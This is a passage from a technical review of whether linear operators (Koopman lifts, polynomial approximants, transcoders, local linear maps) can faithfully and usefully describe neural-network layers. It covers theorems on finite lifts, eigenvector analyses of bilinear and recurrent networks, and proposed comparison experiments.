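Language models probably don't meet these conditions over their full depth. In the 36-layer model that Kayal and Dashti studied, the state changed by roughly a quarter of its size per layer. Some of that change is linear, but ‖F2‖ depends on the worst possible direction, so α‖F2‖ could easily be well above 0.1. Ordinary training also gives no reason for μ to be negative. A negative μ would make information decay across layers, while one purpose of residual connections is to carry it forward unchanged.

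Nonresonance is no easier to satisfy. Any direction the linear part leaves unchanged has an eigenvalue of zero in F1, and zero is resonant because 0 = 0 + 0. Even without such directions, 768 eigenvalues have about 295,000 pairwise sums, so some are likely to fall very close to an eigenvalue.

I'd guess the bounds could cover a few consecutive layers with small updates, but not a whole language model. They are only sufficient conditions, so a truncated lift might still work where they aren't met, but anyone relying on it there would need experimental evidence instead of a proof.

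### Limits on exact finite lifts

A dictionary closed under composition with f would avoid truncation error. For f(x) = 0.5x + 0.25x², no finite dictionary that includes x is closed, because each application of f doubles the degree, as with the squaring map.

This reasoning is an instance of a general approach in *Discrete-time polynomial systems with inputs and outputs* (Sontag, 2026), a revised version of a 1976 thesis. The approach collects everything that a system's outputs can reveal about its state, now or later, into a space of observables. If that space is finite-dimensional, the system has an exact finite description that is linear in the observables for any fixed external input. In the earlier example with λ and μ, the degree never exceeds 2, so the space is finite-dimensional.

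Leaving the state x out of the dictionary doesn't always help. Brunton and colleagues claimed that no system with more than one fixed point (a state the system leaves unchanged) has an exact finite lift that contains the state. The fixed points of a matrix are either zero alone or a whole line, plane or larger subspace, so two or three isolated ones seem impossible.

That claim turned out to be too broad. The lifted states can lie on a curved surface within the larger space, and that surface can cross a line of fixed points in exactly two places. Arathoon and Kvalheim (2023), in *Koopman Embedding and Super-Linearization Counterexamples with Isolated Equilibria*, used this to build a two-dimensional system with two fixed points and an exact lift to three numbers. They then used a 20-dimensional lift to construct examples in which the lifted coordinates include the original state.

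Liu, Ozay and Sontag (2023), in *Properties of Immersions for Systems with Multiple Limit Sets*, found conditions under which a similar claim is true. A limit set is what a trajectory approaches in the long run, such as a fixed point or a repeating cycle. Suppose a system has at least two limit sets but only countably many, and every trajectory stays within a bounded part of the region under study. Then any continuous, exact finite lift maps all the limit sets to the same place, so the lift can't be used to distinguish them. This result doesn't apply to Arathoon and Kvalheim's counterexample because some of its trajectories go off to infinity.

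The map f shows why this happens, although the theorem is about continuous time. 0 and 2 are fixed points of f, and every input between them moves toward 0. Suppose a continuous lift ψ with closure and matrix K covers this range.

1. The lifted states stay bounded, so applying K repeatedly can magnify the difference between two of them by at most some fixed factor.
2. Choose an input just below 2. Because ψ is continuous, its lift is very close to ψ(2).
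3. After many steps, this input has moved almost to 0, while 2 has stayed where it was. The difference between ψ(0) and ψ(2) is therefore at most the fixed factor times the tiny difference in step 2.
4. The starting input can be as close to 2 as we like, so ψ(0) and ψ(2) must be equal.

The truncated matrix for f fails in a related way. Its eigenvalues are 0.5 and 0.25, so it predicts that every input, including 2, decays to zero.

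The Duffing oscillator has three fixed points, so the theorem rules out a faithful finite lift of it over the whole plane. The theorem also explains why some lifts work only on part of the state space. For x' = x − x³, the observable y = 1/x² − 1 obeys y' = −2y exactly, but y is undefined at the fixed point 0 and has the same value at the other two, −1 and 1.

Learned lifts have the same problem. Liu and colleagues proved that no continuous lift that separates the limit sets can fit the data exactly, given enough samples taken at short enough intervals. The result applies to lifts built from polynomials or ordinary neural networks. A lift with a small error can still separate the limit sets, so the result constrains exact lifts more than useful approximations.

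### Why these limits don't rule out lifting one layer

Fixed points and limit sets describe what happens when a system applies the same rule repeatedly. An ordinary layer acts only once, so its lift doesn't need closure. The lift of a fixed number of layers doesn't need it either. For example, powers up to x⁴ are enough to represent two applications of f exactly.

The theorems matter more for networks that reuse their weights. For example, a recurrent network might remember one bit by settling into one of two stable states. With a constant input and bounded states, such a network is the kind of system Liu and colleagues describe, except that it runs in separate time steps. An exact, continuous finite lift would probably have to give both stable states the same description, which would make it useless for explaining what the network remembers.

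### What a Linearizer can't represent

The Linearizer avoids having to find a closed dictionary, but its structure limits which functions it can represent exactly. Berman and colleagues point out that the null space of its matrix A determines which inputs it sends to zero. A null space contains either one point or infinitely many, so a Linearizer can't send exactly three inputs to zero.

A one-dimensional Linearizer can't exactly represent ReLU or the absolute value over the whole line. With a single input and output, A is one number. If A is zero, the function is constant, and otherwise it is one-to-one. ReLU is neither, because it sends all negative inputs to zero but keeps positive inputs distinct. The absolute value is also neither, because it sends −1 and 1 to the same output but sends 0 to a different one.

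Berman and colleagues reply that this needn't stop a Linearizer from fitting any finite dataset, because the unwanted inputs that A sends to zero can lie where there is no data. They add that the same reasoning applies to data on a lower-dimensional surface, which may describe images and text fairly well.

This defense of the Linearizer as a model is reasonable, but it requires enough dimensions to move points around one another. In one dimension, a continuous one-to-one function either always rises or always falls, so no Linearizer can closely fit the absolute value even at −1, 0 and 1. More importantly, fitting a finite dataset is weak evidence of fidelity. A lookup table can also fit one, and neither fit shows how well the copy matches the original layer on new inputs.

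### An experiment on chained lifts

Bilinear networks would be a good place to measure how fast errors build up across layers. Each layer already has an exact quadratic lift, so any error in a chain of layers must come from truncation. The network could be small, for example with 64 inputs, which give 2,145 monomials up to degree 2 and 47,905 up to degree 3.

Researchers would replace one, two, four and eight consecutive MLPs with lifted matrices, without recomputing any products in between. In a transformer, they would record the attention contributions and normalization scaling factors and keep them fixed. They would then test on new text, comparing the total update from the replaced layers with the original update. They should report the share of variance left unexplained and the error on the worst 0.1% of inputs, with a purely linear fit as the baseline.

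A small error over eight layers that fell as the degree rose would be strong evidence that finite lifts can describe several layers at once. If the lift were no better than the linear fit after two or three layers, it would be useful for one layer at most. The same experiment on a standard language model would need fitted lifts. It should include text unlike the text used for fitting, where a polynomial with a low average error is most likely to fail.

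## Whether the linear operator can be read and used

Even a compact, accurate matrix is an interpretation only if someone can learn from it how the layer works. People who study such matrices mostly look at their coefficients, eigenvectors and singular vectors. All of these depend on both the layer and the analyst's choices.

### What a matrix can show

A coefficient is the weight of one observable in one output. In a fitted polynomial, its value depends on which other observables are in the dictionary. With a standard Gaussian input, the best quadratic fit to a ReLU has a coefficient of 0.20 on x². Adding x³ and x⁴ to the dictionary raises this coefficient to 0.30 for the same ReLU. An analyst who interpreted the coefficient as the strength of a mechanism would therefore get a different answer from each dictionary. Exact polynomial lifts avoid this problem because a polynomial layer has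 only one set of coefficients once the coefficients of identical products, such as x₁x₂ and x₂x₁, are averaged.

An eigenvector of a Koopman matrix gives a combination of observables that the map only scales, which can be very informative. Take the earlier map that sends x1 to λx1 and x2 to μx2 + (λ² − μ)x1². The combination x2 − x1² becomes

μx2 + (λ² − μ)x1² − (λx1)² = μ(x2 − x1²).

So the map multiplies x2 − x1² by μ at every step, whatever x1 is, which is hard to see from the original formula. Writing the same observables in another basis changes the eigenvector's entries but not this fact. A larger dictionary can add redundant eigenvalues. The map multiplies x1 by λ, so it also multiplies x1² by λ² and x1³ by λ³, and with all three powers in the dictionary, the linear operator has all three eigenvalues.

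Singular vectors rank input directions by how strongly the matrix amplifies them, so they depend on units. If a layer outputs 2x1 and x2, the leading direction is x1. Recording the input x2 as x2/10 changes its coefficient to 10 and makes it the leading direction. In a polynomial lift, x and x² rarely have comparable sizes, so part of any ranking comes from the scaling. Dividing each observable by its standard deviation is a sensible convention, but other scalings can give different rankings.

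### Eigenvalues of replaced layers

The weakest evidence comes from eigenvalue plots. When Aswani and colleagues replaced layers using delay coordinates, they plotted the eigenvalues of each fitted model beside the unit circle. These are the accuracies for the first hidden layer of their MNIST network:

| Delay | 50 trajectories | 500 trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.48% | 63.53% |
| 10 | 83.24% | 90.21% |

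Longer delays and more trajectories both raised accuracy but had opposite effects on the eigenvalues, so one can't judge a replacement from a plot of its eigenvalues. Aswani and colleagues leave open what the eigenvalues mean and whether anyone could use them to edit a layer.

They also plotted the singular vectors of the stacked states. These look like noise with a delay of 1 and like smooth waves with longer delays. They take the waves as a sign that stacking makes the dynamics linear, but the layout of the data matrix may be a simpler cause. The matrix lays trajectories of twelve states end to end, so similar values recur every twelve columns, and a signal that repeats this regularly tends to produce waves whatever the layer does.

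### Making a surrogate forget a digit

Aswani and Jabari put the matrix K of their Koopman autoencoder to a practical use, which was to make the surrogate forget a class. To forget the digit 4, for example, the method has four steps:

1. Encode the states just before the network's last layer, and find the ones that belong to images of 4.
2. Multiply them by K⁻¹ to find the starting observables that lead there.
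3. Choose a new destination, such as the cluster of states for 9.
4. Use EMMET, an algorithm for editing the weights of language models, to find a new matrix that sends the 4s to the new destination and disturbs everything else as little as possible.

The table gives the surrogate's accuracy on the class it was supposed to forget.

| Task | Class | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 99.23% | 0% |
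| MNIST | 4 | 98.29% | 0% |
| MNIST | 7 | 98.01% | 0% |
| Yin-Yang | Yin | 98.78% | 85.01% |
| Yin-Yang | Yang | 98.27% | 78.88% |
| Yin-Yang | Dots | 99.97% | 62.52% |

On MNIST the edit worked completely, and Aswani and Jabari found no harm to the other digits. They attribute the much weaker results on Yin-Yang to the lack of neural collapse, since a class is hard to move all at once if its states are spread out.

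The edit changes only the surrogate, so the original network still recognizes a 4 as well as before. Anyone who wanted a network without that ability would have to use the surrogate instead. The edit also didn't require knowing what any of the 800 observables represents. Adding a large negative constant to the original network's last-layer score for 4 would also stop it from ever answering "4", and neither change is evidence that anyone understands the network.

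### Eigenvectors of recurrent networks

Naiman and Azencot (2023), in *An Operator Theoretic Approach for Analyzing Sequence Neural Networks*, looked for meaning in the eigenvectors. They chose recurrent networks, for which eigenvalues have a clear meaning. (A 2021 version of the paper was titled *A Koopman Approach to Understanding Sequence Neural Models*.)

They record the network's hidden states, describe them by their principal components, and fit one matrix C that predicts each state from the one before. This is a form of DMD, with no nonlinear observables. They then calculate how many steps a pattern with eigenvalue λ takes to shrink to a small fraction ε of its size:

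τ = log ε / log |λ|.

The first network classifies film reviews as positive or negative with about 87% accuracy. Its state has 256 numbers, but only four eigenvalues of C have a magnitude above 0.99. With ε = 0.01, the corresponding patterns last for about 800 words or more, which is longer than nearly all the reviews. Earlier research on this task had found only one long-lasting direction. Naiman and Azencot conclude that two of the four eigenvectors track positive words and the other two track negative ones. For instance, when the network reads "mess" or "muddled", the state's component along the negative pair jumps. Another eigenvector responds to phrases like "not bad" and "terribly wrong".

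The second network compresses and reconstructs recordings of heartbeats, and flags a beat as abnormal if the reconstruction is poor. Keeping only one pair of eigenvectors and decoding the result gives a curve that matches one part of a normal beat, and different pairs match different parts, such as the dip near the start or the highest peak. Principal components didn't separate the beat this way, which makes the result more convincing because it suggests that the eigenvectors contain something a standard method would miss.

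The readings of film reviews are weaker, because they rely mostly on examples, and in one positive review the word "good" caused no jump. The evidence that C matches the network is also weaker than it looks. Predictions made with C gave the same class as the network for over 99% of reviews and over 97% of heartbeats, but C predicts each state from the true previous state, so its errors can't build up. Predicting no change might also have agreed with the network most of the time, particularly for short reviews, which the researchers padded to 1,000 words.

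C also omits the network's response to the incoming word, "muddled". It describes only how the network retains information from earlier words. An MLP layer retains nothing and only responds to its input, so for that layer the omitted response is the part that matters.

### Removing directions from a ReLU network

Belrose and Rigg checked whether what they found in an approximation had consequences for the original network. Their linear approximant of an MNIST classifier has one coefficient for each of the 784 pixels and ten outputs. Its singular value decomposition gives ten directions u1, …, u10 in pixel space, and the approximant responds to nothing else. They removed the leading k directions from every test image,

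x → x − ∑ᵢ (uᵢ·x) uᵢ,

and ran the original ReLU network on the altered images. Its accuracy fell below 50% after they had removed four directions, and to about chance after all ten. Ten directions are only 1.3% of the 784 dimensions, and people can still read the digits. The accuracy of the approximants fell at almost the same rate.

This is much better evidence than a plot of eigenvalues, because the intervention acts on the network that people want to understand, and the approximants predicted the outcome. However, any classifier is likely to depend on the directions in which the digits differ most. A useful control would be to remove directions found by a linear classifier trained on the same images without using this network. If accuracy fell just as fast, the result would be mostly about MNIST.

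The directions also come from the linear approximant, so the test doesn't cover the interactions that a lift adds. Belrose and Rigg show those interactions in pictures instead. During a long training run, the leading quadratic pattern for the digit 3 looked most like a 3 between about 4,000 and 16,000 steps, and later developed artifacts as the network overfitted.

### Eigenvectors of bilinear layers

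The most detailed readings of a lifted layer are those of Pearce and colleagues. They first choose an output, such as the score for the digit 5. In a bilinear layer this score is a weighted sum of products xᵢxⱼ, and the weights form a symmetric matrix Q. The eigenvectors v and eigenvalues λ of Q turn the sum over pairs into a sum over single directions:

xᵀQx = ∑ₖ λₖ (vₖ·x)².

For example, the product x1x2 has eigenvalues ½ and −½, which gives

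x1x2 = ¼(x1 + x2)² − ¼(x1 − x2)².

An eigenvector of Q is a pattern that the layer detects. Unlike an eigenvector of a Koopman matrix, it doesn't have to persist under repeated application, so it makes sense for a layer that acts only once, even if the output has a different length from the input. The layer squares the input's match with the pattern, so it responds equally to the pattern and its negative.

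In an MNIST classifier with one bilinear layer, each digit has 512 eigenvalues, and only a few are large. For the digit 5, the first two positive eigenvectors detect the horizontal stroke at the top, in different positions, and the next two detect the bottom. Eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues often detect evidence against a 5, such as a curve in the upper right where the stroke should be. On Fashion MNIST, the leading eigenvectors detect edges, including the gap between trouser legs.

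These patterns are fairly stable. The leading eigenvectors of models trained from different starting points had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 means the same direction. Keeping only a few eigenvectors for each digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%.

Pearce and colleagues also tried a task with a known answer, taken from an interpretability challenge. A classifier learns to output "true" if an image resembles a particular picture of a 1 or its negative. The bilinear model they trained on this task had one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector looked like the hidden picture. The task suits the method unusually well, because a square is an ideal way to detect both a picture and its negative. Still, they got the answer from the weights alone, while earlier researchers needed several methods to solve the original challenge, which used a different kind of network.

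They then used eigenvectors to attack an MNIST model. They built a mask from the patterns for a 3, and adding it to other images made the model classify many of them as 3s. The mask caused more errors than one with the same values in random places. Some eigenvectors of a model trained without regularization depended on pixels at the edge of the image, which are almost always blank, and a mask confined to those pixels also made that model misclassify images. Test accuracy alone would probably not have revealed this weakness.

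The language results are less complete. A small transformer trained on children's stories has a feature that becomes active after words like "not" and makes words like "good" more likely. Pearce and colleagues found that it works roughly like a product, in that it needs both a negation and a context where a negative word like "bad" would otherwise be likely. The feature's Q has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, as a product should. An approximation using only those two terms correlated at 0.66 with the feature's activity, or at 0.76 on inputs where the feature was active. Pearce and colleagues describe this circuit as cherry-picked.

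A broader test covered many features in three models, two of them trained on web text. For most features, an approximation using two eigenvectors had a correlation above 0.75 with the feature's actual activation. A correlation of 0.75 still leaves about 44% of the variance unexplained. The test also counted only inputs on which the feature was active, so it would have missed cases where the approximation was active but the feature wasn't.

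The readings also depend on the chosen output. In a digit classifier, adding the same quantity to all ten scores leaves the predictions unchanged, but it changes every Q and therefore the eigenvectors. The difference between two scores avoids this problem, and Pearce and colleagues used one in the task with the hidden picture. Choosing outputs is harder in a language model. They took the outputs from sparse autoencoders, which need data, so this part of the method isn't based on weights alone. They add that an eigenvector isn't guaranteed to have a single meaning, especially when many eigenvalues are large, because eigenvectors must be at right angles to each other and the model's real features may not be.

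### Transcoders

Most attempts to explain the MLPs of existing language models keep a nonlinearity. A transcoder imitates an MLP with a much wider layer in which only a few neurons, usually called features, are active on any input:

z = the k largest entries of W_enc x + b, with the rest set to zero,

y = W_dec z + c.

The hope is that each feature has one clear meaning that people can find by looking at the inputs that activate it. A transcoder is a learned lift with a linear readout, where z is the list of observables and W_dec is the matrix. Everything nonlinear happens in z, so a transcoder is open to the objection about trivial lifts. Its advantage is sparsity, which limits how many observables anyone has to look at for a given input.

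The linear operator isn't a shorter description than the layer itself. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025), each transcoder for Llama 3.1 8B turns 4,096 inputs into 131,072 features, with 128 active at a time. Each transcoder has about 1.07 billion weights, roughly six times as many as the MLP.

Transcoders can replace every MLP in a model with moderate losses. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that replacing all 12 MLPs in CLIP, which matches images with text, lowered its accuracy on a set of icons from 74.3% to 72.9%. But the altered model gave the same top answer as the original for only 90.2% of images, so the small drop in accuracy understates how much its answers changed. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced 32 MLPs in the image generator FLUX.1 and got qualitatively the same pictures, though it warns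 that small errors can compound over layers and denoising steps. Both models are much larger than any in which researchers have replaced trained nonlinear layers with a Koopman matrix.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) criticizes transcoders for having a different form from the network. A transcoder's features don't correspond to particular weights, so they are hard to use for planning a precise edit. The same criticism applies to a fitted Koopman matrix, as the class-forgetting experiment shows. The paper's alternative writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces and keeps the original nonlinearity. It then looks for a small set of pieces that is enough for each input.

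Bushnaq and colleagues tried this on a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The method used about 205 of some 10,000 pieces for each token. With all four MLPs replaced, it predicted text better than transcoders that were allowed a similar number of active parts, but this lead disappeared when the methods were trained on the same objective. Making the transcoders' dictionaries eight times larger produced almost eight times as many features in use. The researchers confirmed that many of these were narrower versions of existing features, a problem called feature splitting. The number of pieces in their own method stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 however many they allowed.

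They also used what they learned to edit the original model's weights by hand and change how it predicts emotions. The Koopman autoencoder hasn't yet been put to this kind of use. But their description is far from complete. With only the pieces the method marks as important, the model predicts text about as well as it did after roughly a tenth of its training.

### Transcoder features that copy neurons

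A more serious problem is that many transcoder features may not describe the layer. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compares 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with a simple baseline that uses the layer's own neurons. For each token, this baseline keeps only the most active neurons and applies one trained matrix to the result.

The transcoders reproduced the layer's output with less error than the pruned neurons did, but the model's next-word predictions changed less when the pruned neurons were put into the model. Some of what the transcoders got right about the output evidently didn't matter to the rest of the model.

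Shabalin and Piotrowski then found that in the later layers, around half of all feature activity came from features that closely match a single neuron. The other features look doubtful on several tests. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, they compared the Jacobians of the transcoder and the MLP, which describe how each one's output responds to small changes in the input. The similarity was about 0.3, where 1 would mean the two matrices are proportional. The neuron-like features alone also reached about 0.3, and all the others together only about 0.05. So the transcoder can roughly match the layer's output while mostly failing to match how that output responds to changes in the input.

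The features also vary with the random starting point of training. Two transcoders with a million features each, trained for the same layer, shared only about 22,000 features. The layer has 20,480 neurons, counting positive and negative activity separately.

Transcoder features were better than neurons at picking out specific two-word phrases, doing so about three-quarters of the time, while neurons almost never did. A neuron's weaker activity also tends to mix several meanings. Still, neurons set a demanding baseline for lifting. A layer's hidden neurons are already an exact lift, and after pruning and one extra matrix they can beat a learned lift several times as wide. A Koopman or polynomial lift would have to do better than these neurons to be worth using.

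### A linear map for each input

Another option is to use a different matrix for each input. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) finds matrices that reproduce the outputs of Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models with a relative error of about one in a million, far lower than any finite lift of a language model's layer achieves.

The method runs the model once and then treats certain factors, such as the gates in the MLPs, as constants, which makes the rest of the calculation linear. A simple example is y = x·x at x = 3. Holding one factor at 3 gives y = 3x, which is exact at x = 3. At x = 3.1, however, it gives 9.3 instead of 9.61, and its slope is 3, while the true slope at x = 3 is 6. The linear map therefore reproduces the output for one input exactly, but its prediction of how a small change to that input affects the output can be badly wrong.

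For ReLU networks without bias terms, the ordinary Jacobian reproduces the output and correctly predicts the effect of small changes to the input, as long as the same neurons stay active. Arcadia Science's *Equivalent linear mappings of deep networks are a promising path for biology* (2025) describes using such networks in genetics. In simulated data, averaging the Jacobians over many inputs recovered the true effect of each gene variant, and averaging them over all combinations of two variants recovered how strongly the two interact. These averages are closely related to the linear and quadratic coefficients in a polynomial lift, so the two approaches can lead to the same description.

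Local linear descriptions require a separate matrix for every input, which Arcadia Science describes as exchanging a very hard mathematical problem for a hard data problem. Moon (2025), in *From Black-Box to White-Box*, tries to shorten each description by ranking combinations of hidden neurons. A combination ranks highly if it responds strongly to changes in the input and strongly affects the output. Even in networks with four or six hidden neurons, the top-ranked combination could shift to different neurons when the input changed.

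A sparse mixture of linear transforms is a compromise between one matrix and a separate matrix for each input. It has a fixed stock of matrices M1, M2 and so on, and a gate that turns on a few of them:

y = ∑ₜ gₜ(x) Mₜ x.

This mixture is also a lift, with one observable gₜ(x)xⱼ for each pair of matrix and input. A ReLU layer without bias terms is an example, in which each neuron contributes one very simple matrix and a gate that is either 1 or 0. The mixture is useful if far fewer gates can reproduce the layer's output, because an analyst could then study each matrix and learn when it applies. Bushnaq and colleagues group these mixtures with transcoders and criticize both because their form differs from the network's.

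### Comparing the methods on one layer

Pearce and colleagues don't compare their eigenvectors with transcoders in their main experiments, and Belrose and Rigg study only image classifiers. Bushnaq and colleagues compare transcoders with pieces of weight matrices, while Shabalin and Piotrowski compare transcoders with neurons. None of these four studies compares a Koopman or polynomial lift with a transcoder, a mixture of linear transforms or a local linear map on the same layer of a language model.

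Researchers could compare five descriptions of one MLP from the small model that Bushnaq and colleagues trained: a quadratic approximant, a fitted Koopman matrix, a transcoder, a mixture of linear transforms and the layer's own pruned neurons. This model would suit the comparison because its MLPs have 768 inputs and 3,072 neurons, as in GPT-2 small, and use GELU, for which closed-form polynomial approximants exist. Each description should use about the same number of values per token. Researchers would measure the error in the layer's output, the change in the model's predictions and the similarity of the Jacobians.

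They should also repeat every fit with new data and new random starting points. A quadratic approximant calculated from the weights has an advantage here because nothing in it is random, but it may approximate rarely active neurons poorly.

The most important test would be whether people can use the lift to predict the effects of changes to the layer or its input. Someone given only the lifted matrix or only the pruned neurons, and not the layer itself, would predict the effect of a particular change, such as removing one direction from the input or deleting part of a weight matrix. Researchers would then make that change in the original model. Predictions from the lift would have to be more accurate than predictions from the pruned neurons, across many changes that the lift's designers hadn't chosen, and the lift would need few enough coefficients or eigenvectors for a person to work through.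 Otherwise, the lifted matrix would be a good imitation of the layer, but people who wanted to understand the layer would do better to look at its neurons.
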